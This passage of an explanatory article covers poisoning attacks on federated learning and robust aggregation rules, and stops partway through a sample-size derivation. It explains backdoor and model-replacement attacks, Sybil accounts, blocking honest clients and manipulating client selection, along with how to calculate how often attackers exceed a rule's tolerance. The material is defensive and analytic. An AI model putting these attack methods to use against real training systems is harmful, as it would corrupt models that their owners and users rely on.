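# Attacks and defences in federated learning when the number of malicious clients changes from round to round

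## Federated training, poisoning and the tolerated number of malicious clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. A central server holds the model. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends back only its update, which is the resulting change to the model's parameters. The server then combines the updates. This cycle is called a round, and a training run may take thousands of rounds. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name and the standard procedure in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). By 2019, Google was training its Gboard phone keyboard this way and Apple was training its "Hey Siri" voice classifier this way, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues,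 2019).

Since the data never leave the clients, the server cannot check how a client computed its update. An attacker who controls a client's updates can therefore send any update through it. Such a client is called malicious, or Byzantine in theoretical papers. The usual defence replaces the server's averaging with a formula that limits the influence of outlying updates. For most such formulas, the protection holds only up to a maximum number of malicious clients per round. Random sampling of clients can push the actual number above that maximum, and so can an attacker who times the attack.

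### One round of federated averaging

Federated averaging runs as follows.

1. The server picks a random set $S_t$ of the registered clients and sends them the current model $w_t$.
2. Each selected client $k$ splits its $m_k$ training examples into small batches. For each batch it moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, the measure of the model's error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; \text{batch})$, where $\eta$ is the step size. It may go through its data once or several times.
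3. The client sends back its new model or, what comes to the same thing, the difference $u_k$ between its new model and $w_t$.
4. The server averages the updates, weighting each by the amount of data behind it, and adds the result to the model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{m_k}{M_t}\, u_k, \qquad M_t = \sum_{k \in S_t} m_k.$$

In a simple example, a model has one parameter, currently 2.0, and five clients with equal amounts of data send updates of 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4. The average is 1.0, so the model moves to 3.0. If an attacker controls the fifth client and sends −8.6 instead of 1.4, the updates add up to −5.0, the average is −1.0, and the model moves to 1.0, the same distance in the opposite direction.

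The value −1.0 is only an example. An attacker who knows the other four updates can produce any average $U$ by sending $5U - 3.6$. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved the general version: if the server combines updates by any weighted sum with non-zero weights, a single malicious client can make the result equal any vector it chooses. The weights are another weakness, because the server often has to rely on the client's own report of $m_k$. The robust formulas below treat all updates equally. Plain averaging remains vulnerable. In the tests of *XFED* (2026), which introduces an attack whose malicious clients need not collude, both the new attack and older ones were very effective against federated averaging, and the new attack grew more effective as the malicious share rose from 1% to 30%.

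### What the attacker changes, and what for

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey with a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, sorts attacks by where the attacker interferes. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples and lets the client train on them as usual. The simplest case is label flipping. With ten classes numbered 0 to 9, a client might relabel every 0 as 9 and every 3 as 6. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training procedure or the finished update. Sending −8.6 was model poisoning, and so is reversing the sign of an honest update or sending random noise. Hybrid attacks combine data and model poisoning.

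A model poisoner can send any vector as its update, while a data poisoner is limited to updates that some training run would produce. The cleverer model poisoners still avoid sending huge values. In the attack known as A Little Is Enough, the attacker estimates the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates for each parameter, then shifts its own update a limited number of standard deviations from the mean so that it looks like an honest client's.

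Attackers also differ in their goals. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the model's overall accuracy or stop training from converging. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model give particular wrong answers. The best-known targeted attack is the backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only on inputs the attacker has chosen. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign bears a certain sticker. Because the model behaves normally on all other inputs, an operator who monitors only overall accuracy will not notice the backdoor. Backdoors are therefore measured by the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer.

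Attackers mostly use model poisoning for untargeted attacks and data or hybrid poisoning for targeted ones, but the overlap is large. In the model replacement attack, the attacker trains a backdoored model and multiplies its update by $n/\eta_s$, where $n$ is the number of participants and $\eta_s$ is the server's step size. This cancels the division by $n$ in the server's average.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

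An aggregation rule is the formula the server uses to combine the updates from one round. From here on, $n$ is the number of updates in the round, and $f$ is the tolerated number, meaning the largest number of malicious clients for which the rule's guarantee holds. For most rules, the operator sets $f$ in advance and the server doesn't measure it.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each coordinate separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of the $n$ numbers in each coordinate. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the $n$ numbers, drops the $f$ smallest and the $f$ largest, and averages the rest:

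$$\frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f} x_{(j)}, \qquad x_{(1)} \le x_{(2)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}.$$

In the earlier example of five clients, one of them malicious, the sorted updates are −8.6, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the mean of the four honest ones is 0.9. The median of all five is also 0.9. The trimmed mean with $f = 1$ drops −8.6 and the honest value 1.1 and gives 0.83, so both methods give a result close enough to the honest mean to use.

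Suppose three of five clients are malicious and send −8.6, while the two honest clients send 0.6 and 0.9. The median is −8.6. The trimmed mean with $f = 1$ drops the lowest and highest values and averages the other three, which gives −5.53. Raising $f$ to 2, the most that five updates allow, leaves only the middle value, −8.6. No formula can be right in every case, because the server receives numbers without labels. It would receive the same five numbers if the three clients sending −8.6 were honest and the other two were malicious, so any rule that handles one case correctly must fail in the other.

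An aggregation rule can fail well before malicious clients form a majority. Suppose two malicious clients send −8.6 and three honest clients send 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. The median is 0.6, an honest value, but the trimmed mean with $f = 1$ is −2.37 because there are more malicious clients than the operator chose to tolerate. A round in which the malicious count exceeds $f$ is called an exposed round. The rule's guarantee no longer holds in an exposed round, but the model does not necessarily fail. If the two malicious clients had sent 0.5, they would have done no harm.

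Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which compares whole updates. It scores each update $u_i$ by the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours among the other updates, and returns the update with the lowest score. In the example with one malicious client, Krum with $f = 1$ returns 1.0. The score uses only near neighbours because, if it covered all updates, several malicious clients could send distant vectors to drag the mean away from the honest group, and another could submit that mean and be selected.

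Krum's guarantee requires

$$n \ge 2f + 3.$$

The reason is that up to $f$ of the $n-f-2$ neighbours of any update may be malicious, which leaves at least $n-2f-2$ honest ones, and the proof needs at least one. Five updates therefore tolerate one malicious client, and ten tolerate three. The proof also needs the honest updates to be close together compared with the length of the true gradient, which is the direction they should point in on average. This requirement gets less attention, and attackers can exploit it. *Fall of Empires* (2019) takes the tightest case, $n = 2f+3$, and has every malicious client send the same short vector pointing against the honest mean. Each copy then has $f-1$ neighbours at distance zero and needs only two honest updates to complete its list of $f+1$ neighbours. With enough honest clients, Krum picks the malicious vector.

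### What a robust rule promises

These rules have a common standard. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, defined it, and Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, restated it with the sample size spelled out. In words: whichever $n-f$ of the updates are the honest ones, the rule's output lies near their mean, and the squared error is at most a constant $\kappa$ times their variance. In symbols, a rule $A$ is $(n, f, \kappa)$-robust, with $f < n/2$, if for all vectors $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and every subset $H$ of $n-f$ of them,

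$$\left\| A(u_1,\dots,u_n) - \bar u_H \right\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \left\| u_i - \bar u_H \right\|^2,$$

where $\bar u_H$ is the mean of the subset. The demand covers every subset because the server doesn't know which one is honest.

The 2023 paper also proves that no rule can have $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, and works out constants for the common rules. With 100 updates in a round these come to:

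| Rule | $f=1$ | $f=10$ | $f=25$ | $f=40$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.84 | 4.5 | 36 |
| Median | 4.1 | 5.1 | 9 | 36 |
| Krum (adapted) | 6.1 | 6.8 | 9 | 18 |
| Lower limit for any rule | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 2 |

The values in the table are proven upper bounds for the worst case, not measured errors, and small differences between rows mean little. The change along a row matters more because an operator who sets $f$ high to be safe gets a weaker guarantee in every round, including rounds with no attackers. The table's variant of Krum uses the $n-f$ nearest vectors (counting each update as its own neighbour) and needs only $n > 2f$, so a claim about "Krum" may refer to either of two rules that tolerate different numbers of malicious clients.

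How strict the definition is depends on the variance of the honest updates. If all honest clients sent the same vector, a robust rule would have to return it exactly. Real clients hold heterogeneous data, meaning that their data sets differ in distribution, so their honest updates differ too. This makes attacks harder to detect, because a malicious client can look like an honest client with unusual data.

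*Fall of Empires* gives a small example of the damage. Three honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with mean 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way even though the malicious clients are in the minority. This result doesn't violate the median's robustness guarantee. The squared error is 0.04, which is 1.5 times the honest variance, and no rule can guarantee a factor below 2 for five updates with $f = 2$.

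Heterogeneity also explains why the constants for median and Krum stay above 4 in the table even at $f = 1$. Suppose 98 honest clients split evenly, 49 sending −1 and 49 sending +1, and two malicious clients also send +1. The honest mean is 0, but the median of all 100 values is 1 and the trimmed mean with $f = 2$ is about 0.02. More training rounds don't remove this kind of error. When every client sends a full gradient each round, Allouah and colleagues bound the squared gradient of the final model by $4\kappa G^2$ plus a term that shrinks with the number of rounds, where $G^2$ is an upper bound on the variance between honest clients' gradients. Newer aggregation rules are designed to reduce $\kappa$ when data are heterogeneous, but they cannot reduce it to zero.

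### Large populations and small groups

Who the clients are decides how firmly an operator can know the malicious count. Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings.

In cross-device training, the clients are phones or other small devices. In figures from 2019, the population is a million to ten billion devices, and the server selects 50 to 5,000 of them for each of 500 to 10,000 rounds. A given device will probably take part only once in a training run, and the server has no identifiers to recognise it by. At least 5% of the devices in a round are expected to drop out before they report, so even $n$ isn't certain beforehand.

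In cross-silo training, the clients are organisations, typically 2 to 100. They are almost always available, the server can identify each one, and all of them may take part in every round. If two of ten hospitals are malicious and both attack in every round, the server receives two malicious updates out of ten each time, so setting $f = 2$ in a trimmed mean is high enough for every round.

When the clients are phones, the number of malicious participants can change from round to round. The global malicious share is the malicious fraction of all registered clients. The per-round malicious count is the number of malicious clients taking part in a particular round, and the guarantee depends on this count, not on the global share. The cross-device tests in *XFED* used 10,000 clients and drew 1% of them, or 100, in each round. With a global share of 10%, a round contains ten malicious clients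 on average, but one draw may include six and the next fifteen. If an operator sets the tolerated number $f$ to 10 because the global share is 10%, the guarantee won't cover the many rounds with more than ten malicious clients.

In a 2024 experiment, Allouah and colleagues trained an image classifier for 500 rounds with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious. They used a strong aggregation rule and set the tolerated number of malicious clients at half of each sample, the highest useful value. Training still failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. According to their theory, this happens because at least one of 500 small samples is likely to have a malicious majority, even though only 20% of all clients are malicious.

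## Describing how an attacker's numbers can change from round to round

In the experiment with 150 clients, the number of malicious clients in a round varied only because the server sampled clients at random. An attacker can also vary the number on purpose, by having some of its clients behave honestly for a while or by interfering with which clients take part. To calculate the risk, a defender first has to specify which of these methods the attacker can use.

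### What to write down about the attacker

A threat model is a written set of assumptions about an attacker. For a federated run, it should cover how many clients the attacker holds, what the attacker controls and observes, and the attack budget.

The number of malicious clients in any round cannot exceed the number the attacker controls. That limit should be given as a count as well as a share of all clients, because 5% of 200 clients is only 10, while 5% of a million is 50,000, which would be much harder for an attacker to get.

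Control means what the attacker can change on each client (its data, or the update itself) and how often. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, call an attack offline if the attacker poisons the clients' data once, before training starts, and online if the attacker adapts the attack throughout training. An offline attack can still affect many rounds, because a phone with relabelled photos sends a poisoned update every time the server selects it. *From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (2020) separates colluding attackers from solo ones, and only colluding clients can agree to attack in the same round.

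An attacker who controls a client can see the global model, that client's own trained model and its data, according to *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022). *Shielding Federated Learning* (2022) adds three levels of knowledge about the rest of the system. An agnostic attacker knows neither the honest clients' updates nor the aggregation rule, a partial-knowledge attacker knows the honest updates, and a full-knowledge attacker knows both. The paper calls the agnostic attack the weakest and most realistic.

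To time an attack, the attacker mainly needs to know which of its own clients are in the current round. Selected clients receive the model before replying, so colluding clients can count themselves and then decide what to send. The server can't count them. Future rounds are harder to predict, and the attacker in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) doesn't know when the server will next select it.

### The attack budget

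The attack budget is the total number of malicious updates the attacker submits over the training run. If $b_t$ is the malicious count in round $t$ and there are $T$ rounds, the budget is

$$B = \sum_{t=1}^{T} b_t.$$

A dormant client, meaning one that the attacker controls but that behaves honestly for now, adds nothing to $b_t$, because its update is honest. (Some papers use "attack budget" for the distance a malicious update may lie from the global model, which is a different quantity.)

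Suppose a run has 500 rounds with 10 clients each, and the attacker has a budget of 500 malicious updates. The attacker can send one in every round, or five in each of 100 rounds and none in the other 400. Both plans make 10% of the 5,000 updates malicious, so the average share doesn't distinguish them. If the server uses a trimmed mean with $f = 4$, the largest value ten updates allow, the first plan produces no exposed rounds and the second produces 100.

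An exposed round requires at least $f+1$ malicious updates, so a budget of $B$ updates allows at most $\lfloor B/(f+1) \rfloor$ exposed rounds. Here the limit is 100, which the second plan reaches. The first plan needs only one malicious client that takes part in every round, while the second needs five malicious clients taking part together in each of 100 rounds. The threat model therefore needs to specify both the budget and the number of clients the attacker holds.

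### Participation schedules

The sequence $b_1, b_2, \dots, b_T$ is the participation schedule. Seven patterns cover most of what researchers have tested, and an attacker can combine them.

With a **constant count**, the same number of malicious clients attacks in every round. This happens naturally in cross-silo training, where all clients take part in every round, but with random selection it happens only if an experimenter forces it. *DROP* (2025) criticises the evaluation of an earlier defence, FLIP, for including exactly four malicious clients among the ten in each round. If 40% of a large population were malicious, random draws of ten clients would include five or more malicious ones in about 37% of rounds.

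In random sampling from a fixed pool, the attacker controls the same clients throughout, and each one attacks whenever the server selects it. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes this model and notes that the number of malicious clients in a round can range from zero to the size of the pool or the sample, whichever is smaller. In *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024), 4 of 40 clients are malicious and the server draws 10, so malicious clients can make up 0% to 40% of a round. The name "fixed-pool" comes from *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020), which tested pools of 0.5% to 5% of all clients.

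In a **fixed-frequency** attack, one malicious client appears at regular intervals. Sun and colleagues compared this with random sampling. To make the comparison fair, they set the interval to $1/(\varepsilon n)$ rounds, where $\varepsilon$ is the global share of malicious clients and $n$ is the number of clients per round. With 30 clients per round, a 3.3% share means one attacker every round, and a 0.33% share means one every ten rounds. They found that the two schedules had similar effects, though fixed frequency was slightly stronger.

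Researchers like the fixed-frequency schedule because results vary less between runs. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) defends it as an approximation when malicious clients are a small part of the population and no round contains more than one. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) still uses it, with one of 200 clients attacking every ten rounds for the first 200 rounds, or 20 attacks in total. A schedule with at most one attacker per round never produces an exposed round against a rule with $f \ge 1$, so it cannot test how such a rule performs in exposed rounds.

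In a **single burst**, all the malicious updates fall in one stretch of consecutive rounds. The shortest burst is a one-shot attack, which lasts one round. In one test, Wang and colleagues used a burst of 50 rounds.

The number of malicious clients can rise over the run, perhaps because the attacker keeps infecting phones, or fall, perhaps because the operator finds and removes the infected ones. In most tested versions, the change is abrupt. For example, *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) includes a late attack in which no malicious clients participate until round 75.

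In **alternation with dormancy**, malicious clients switch between attacking and behaving honestly, often to earn trust from a server that scores clients on past behaviour. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a version in which each malicious client decides independently in each round whether to attack.

In **identity switching**, different clients are malicious at different times, whether or not the count changes. The simulations in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023) keep the proportion of malicious clients fixed, but a client that behaves honestly in one round may be malicious in another. This doesn't affect an aggregation rule that treats each round separately, but it may affect a defence that tracks individual clients across rounds. The theory of how much that history still helps is covered with those defences.

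Under these schedules a budget of about 500 updates, with ten clients per round and $f = 4$, gives very different results:

| Schedule | Malicious clients per round | Exposed rounds out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant count | 1 in every round | 0 |
| Random sampling, 10% of a large population malicious | 1 on average | 0.8 expected |
| Fixed frequency, with a group of five | 5 in every fifth round | 100 |
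| Single burst | 5 in each of rounds 201 to 300 | 100 |
| Growth | 0 for 300 rounds, then 1, 2, 3 and 4 for 50 rounds each | 0 |
| Dormancy, five clients deciding independently | each attacks with probability 0.2 | 0.16 expected |
| Dormancy, five clients deciding together | all 5 in 100 scattered rounds | 100 |
| Identity switching | 1 in every round, a different client each time | 0 |

### Deliberate variation and chance

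The two dormancy rows have the same clients and budget, and differ only in coordination. That difference affects how to read published results. In the image tests of Zhang, Yang and colleagues, the higher "malicious ratio" is 60% of 20 clients, so up to 12 clients attack in a given round, but some of the 12 may behave honestly. If each attacked with probability one half, the average round would have six malicious updates, and malicious updates would outnumber honest ones in only about one round in 315. A defence that does well under that schedule might still fail against 12 clients that always attack together.

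When the server samples at random and the attacker can't influence the draw, deliberate timing can only lower the count. If three malicious clients are in the sample, the attacker can use any number from zero to three. Dormancy therefore adds no exposed rounds beyond those that sampling produces, but it lets the attacker keep its clients honest until a draw puts more than $f$ of them in one round, and attack only then. In cross-silo training, where the attacker's clients are always present, the attacker can set the count to any number up to the total it controls.

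Attacks that optimise the malicious count itself appear to be rare, if there are any. Several recent attacks adapt from round to round, but they adapt the content of the updates:

- *Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most reward. The program's input is the current model and the set of malicious clients that the server has sampled, and its output is the updates they send. The number sampled is therefore given, although a learned policy could in principle have some of those clients send honest updates.
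- The attacker in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) checks whether recent rounds moved the model's parameters in the intended directions more often than the half expected by chance, and adjusts the strength of the malicious updates accordingly.
- In *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026), a coordinator optimises the updates of a group of malicious clients.

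The closest example of an attacker choosing its numbers each round comes from radio jamming. *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks* (2022) let an attacker jam up to $K$ clients in a round while keeping the average at $M$, and compared this with jamming the same $M$ clients in every round. The varying attack was less effective in all but one kind of case. This is weak evidence about poisoning, because jammed clients are honest clients whose messages don't arrive, and the test had no aggregation guarantee that a round with many jammed clients could have broken. By the arithmetic of the 500-round example, a poisoner facing a rule with a fixed $f$ would do better to concentrate its malicious clients in fewer rounds.

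### How attackers gain influence over their share

The most direct method is to register more clients under fake identities. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues define a Sybil attack as one in which attackers join together or simulate fictitious clients. This raises the malicious share of all clients, and so the average number of malicious clients per round. It is easy to do where an account needs no proof of a real device or person.

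The server can only select available clients, which for phones usually means those that are idle, charged and on a good connection. Honest phones meet these conditions for part of the day, while an attacker can keep its phones plugged in around the clock. Suppose 10% of registered phones are malicious and always available, and honest phones are available 20% of the time. Malicious phones then make up $0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2)$, or 36%, of the phones the server can choose from. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* models this kind of influence with a parameter $\alpha$, the probability that each selected participant is malicious. This probability applies until the attacker has no more clients to add to the round.

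Some servers don't select clients at random, and an attacker can exploit their selection rules. Németh, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning*, describe a method called FedCS, in which clients estimate how long their training will take and the server keeps only the fast ones. A malicious client can report a short time to get selected. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) also warns about clients that exaggerate their capabilities for this purpose. Németh and colleagues point out that if a server prefers clients with small updates, an attacker can get selected over honest clients by training a backdoor with a very small step size. Random selection gives an attacker no criterion to imitate, but it takes longer to reach a good model in some settings.

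*Blocking honest clients.* An attacker who controls a router or can jam a radio link can stop honest updates from arriving, which raises the malicious share without adding malicious clients. If four of a round's 20 clients are malicious, blocking eight honest clients raises the malicious share from 20% to 33% (four of 12). If the server sets $f$ to a quarter of the updates it receives, $f$ drops from five to three, which is too low for a round with four malicious clients.

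Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, tested blocking for a different purpose, to ruin the model's accuracy on one class. Encryption doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker only needs to see who takes part and to receive the global model, which it can do by joining as a client. It works like this:

1. After each round, the attacker measures how much the model's loss on the target class has fallen.
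2. It credits that improvement to every client it saw in the round, and averages each client's credits over many rounds. With 100 clients and 10 per round, it takes about 46 rounds to see everyone at least once.
3. It then blocks the clients with the highest averages whenever they take part.

In a text-classification test, blocking five clients cut accuracy on the target class from 87% to 17%, and adding a poisoning attack of the same size cut it to zero. In an image task, an attacker who could observe only a third of the clients still caused a relative drop of 43%. In Severi and colleagues' defence, the server computes the same averages and selects the most helpful clients more often, which raised accuracy in the text test to 96% under the blocking attack. Adding a limit on the size of each update raised accuracy on the target class to 94% under the combined attack. However, selection now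 depends on what clients have sent, so malicious clients can try to be selected more often by sending updates that look helpful.

Robust aggregation normally assumes an honest server. Some designs try to avoid this assumption by running the server's code in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *DIST-FL* that the operator can still manipulate client selection from outside, either by dropping messages before they reach the protected code or by restoring an earlier saved state to repeat the random draw until it produces a suitable set of clients.

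In one of their tests, the operator chose 50 clients from 75, leaving out 25 that held pictures of trucks, and the model then recognised trucks poorly. Repeating the draw could also raise the malicious share, though none of the tests they describe in detail does this. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 10 at random, the draw contains five or more malicious clients about once in 1,500 tries. An operator who can repeat the draw in secret would therefore need about 1,500 tries for each exposed round at $f = 4$.

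Wu and colleagues propose spreading the server over several machines that share an append-only record, so that no single operator can rewind the run unnoticed. The leading machine must also collect lists of received updates from a minimum number of the other machines before it starts combining updates, which stops it from quietly dropping some. They ran the defence on 50 cloud machines with up to 3,400 clients. It protects the draw that selects clients and the delivery of their updates, but does nothing about malicious clients selected in a fair draw.

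### Which malicious shares are realistic

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2021 that research on untargeted attacks had assumed far too many malicious clients. Earlier papers used 20% to 50%. For large cross-device systems, Shejwalkar and colleagues put the practical limit at about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device. Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones.

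Their argument is mainly about cost. They price a phone at about $25, not counting the work of breaking into it, evading malware detection and keeping the malicious code compatible with a frequently updated app. At that price, 0.01% of a billion phones costs $2.5 million and 25% costs over $6 billion. They also doubt that someone with that many phones would choose poisoning, since bank fraud or ransomware pays better. An insider at the app's developer could more plausibly control a double-digit percentage of the phones, but would probably control the server too. They consider model poisoning unlikely to be a major risk in cross-silo training, because contracts bind the clients and professionals maintain their software.

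These limits are expert estimates drawn from surveys and discussions with practitioners, not counts of compromised devices. They also assume that the operator already blocks fake accounts. The paper argues that an operator with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before deploying federated learning.

If the estimates are right, chance alone rarely creates an exposed round in a very large system. With 100 clients per round, a malicious client is selected on average once every 10 rounds if 0.1% of clients are malicious, and once every 100 rounds if 0.01% are. Several malicious clients in the same round would suggest interference with client selection or availability.

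Later experiments have continued to use higher shares, up to 30% in *XFED* and 80% in *EnCAgg*, both from 2026. Such shares are of little relevance to a keyboard with a billion users, but a share well above 0.1% isn't absurd for a small federation. The attacker pays for each device, whatever the size of the population. Fifty phones at $25 each cost $1,250, and they would make up 5% of the clients in a medical study with 1,000 registered phones.

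## Calculating how often malicious clients will exceed the tolerated number

If 50 of 1,000 registered phones are malicious, a random sample of ten contains 0.5 malicious clients on average, but the risk comes from the rare samples that contain more than the tolerated number, $f$. The probability of such a sample depends on $f$, the sample size $n$, the number of registered clients $N$ and the number of malicious clients among them, $M$. The operator knows or chooses all of these except $M$, which has to come from the threat model.

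### The chance in one round and over a whole run

Suppose the server draws $n$ different clients and every group of $n$ is equally likely. There are $\binom{N}{n}$ such groups. A group with exactly $i$ malicious clients consists of $i$ of the $M$ malicious clients and $n-i$ of the $N-M$ honest ones, so there are $\binom{M}{i}\binom{N-M}{n-i}$ of them. Dividing gives the probability of a malicious count of $i$, known as the hypergeometric distribution:

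$$P(b_t = i) = \frac{\binom{M}{i}\binom{N-M}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

An exposed round has at least $f+1$ malicious clients, so its probability is

$$q = \sum_{i=f+1}^{\min(n,M)} \frac{\binom{M}{i}\binom{N-M}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

If the server draws a new set of clients each round, independently of earlier draws, the rounds are independent. The probability that all $T$ rounds stay within the limit is then $(1-q)^T$, and the probability of at least one exposed round is $1-(1-q)^T$. The expected number of exposed rounds is $Tq$, whether or not the rounds are independent.

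Suppose a system has 1,000 clients, of which 100 are malicious, and selects 10 per round, with $f = 4$. The chance of exactly five malicious clients in a round is 0.139%, the chance of exactly six is 0.012%, and higher counts add less than 0.001%. The total, $q$, is about 0.15% per round, which gives a 53% chance of at least one exposed round in 500. The table repeats the calculation for other values of $M$. All its values come from the formulas, not from measurements.

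| Malicious clients out of 1,000 | Chance per round | Expected exposed rounds in 500 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005% | 0.03 | 2.6% |
| 100 | 0.15% | 0.8 | 53% |
| 150 | 0.95% | 4.8 | 99% |
| 200 | 3.2% | 16 | over 99.9% |

Doubling the malicious clients from 100 to 200 multiplies the number of exposed rounds by about 21. An estimate of $M$ could easily be off by a factor of two, which would change the result from perhaps one exposed round in total to about one in every 30.

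Odd sample sizes are better when $f$ is as high as a median or trimmed mean allows. Samples of nine and ten clients both allow $f = 4$, so the tenth client only adds another chance of selecting a malicious one. With 100 malicious clients, the risk of exceeding $f$ at least once in 500 rounds is 34% for samples of nine and 53% for samples of ten. It falls to 12% for samples of eleven, where $f$ can rise to 5.

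For a very large population, the binomial distribution is close enough and easier to compute. It treats each sampled client as malicious with probability $M/N$, independently of the others. In the example, it gives 0.16% instead of 0.15%.

The same calculation can be used to check published experiments. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* reports an experiment with 40 clients, four of them malicious. Each of the 30 training rounds draws 10 clients, and the trimmed mean drops two values from each end. A round is therefore exposed if it draws three or four malicious clients, which happens 4.2% of the time, so 72% of runs have at least one exposed round. Under FLStealth, an attack that keeps each malicious model close to an honestly trained one, the average test loss with the trimmed mean was about 3.3 million, compared with 3.2 with no attack. Each figure is an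 average over ten runs, of which about seven would be expected to contain an exposed round. Those rounds may explain some or all of the increase, but FLStealth may also do harm in rounds within the limit. Dropping four values from each end would have prevented exposed rounds, because there were only four malicious clients.

### The same sample under different rules

Some aggregation rules need more updates for each malicious client they tolerate, which lowers the largest possible $f$. Bulyan is the most demanding of the common ones. It first selects updates by applying Krum repeatedly, then averages the middle values in each coordinate, and it needs $n \ge 4f+3$. For 1,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, and draws of ten, the arithmetic is:

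| Rule | Requirement | Largest $f$ | Chance of an exposed round | Expected in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | $n \ge 2f+1$ | 4 | 0.15% | 0.8 |
| Krum (original) | $n \ge 2f+3$ | 3 | 1.2% | 6 |
| Bulyan | $n \ge 4f+3$ | 1 | 26% | 132 |

Defences compared on the same ten clients therefore have very different numbers of exposed rounds. Bulyan would not necessarily fail in all 132 of its exposed rounds.

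In *SWB-DM*, Saranraj, Saranya and colleagues (2026) tested Bulyan at its limit. They trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 20 clients and 11 per round. With four malicious clients they set $f = 2$, which needs exactly 11 updates, and accuracy was about 52% under two strong attacks. With six malicious clients they set $f = 3$, which needs 15 updates, and accuracy fell to 10%, no better than random guessing. They interpreted this drop as a sharp boundary where the guarantee ends.

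The sampling probabilities make that reading doubtful. In the experiments, $f$ is the average malicious count, rounded down. With four of 20 clients malicious, $f$ is 2, but a uniform draw of 11 clients contains three or more malicious ones 37% of the time. The guarantee would not have applied in three or four rounds out of ten, yet Bulyan held up. It may have collapsed at $f = 3$ because its two steps leave $n-4f$ values to average in each coordinate, which is three when $f = 2$ but negative when $f = 3$.

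### When malicious clients take part more often

So far every client has had the same chance of selection. An attacker can raise that chance, for instance by keeping its phones plugged in. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, write the expected malicious share among participants as

$$\varepsilon_{\text{active}} = \frac{M p_B}{M p_B + (N-M)\, p_H},$$

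where $p_B$ and $p_H$ are the probabilities that a malicious and an honest client take part.

If the 100 malicious clients in the example are three times as likely to take part as the honest ones, their expected share rises from 10% to $300/(300+900)$, or 25%. By the binomial formula, the chance of five or more in a sample of ten is then about 8%, or 39 exposed rounds in 500. That is about 50 times as many as with equal availability, whereas doubling the number of malicious clients gave only 16 exposed rounds. An operator whose clients vary in availability should run the calculation with the malicious share among available clients. A single average may still be too optimistic. If honest phones go offline at certain hours, most of the exposed rounds will fall in those hours.

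Exposed rounds can also come in clusters. Maric and Abbas consider networks that include satellites, where orbits determine which clients can connect, so one round's participants resemble the next round's. The formula $1-(1-q)^T$ doesn't apply there because the rounds aren't independent. The expected number of exposed rounds is still the sum of the chances in each round, but a cluster of them may affect the model more than the same number spread out.

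### How many clients to draw

An operator can also fix an acceptable risk and calculate the sample size it requires. Allouah and colleagues derived a condition for this in terms of the global malicious share, $\varepsilon = M/N$, and the acceptable chance of at least one exposed round in the run, $\delta$.

1. A standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, says that the malicious count in one round reaches $f$ with probability at most $e^{-nD(f/n,\,\varepsilon)}$. Here $D(\alpha,\beta) = \alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$, which is zero when the two fractions are equal and grows as they move apart.
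2. The chance that an event happens in at least one of $T$ rounds is at most $T$ times its chance in a single round. It is enough, then, to keep the chance per round at or below $\delta/T$.
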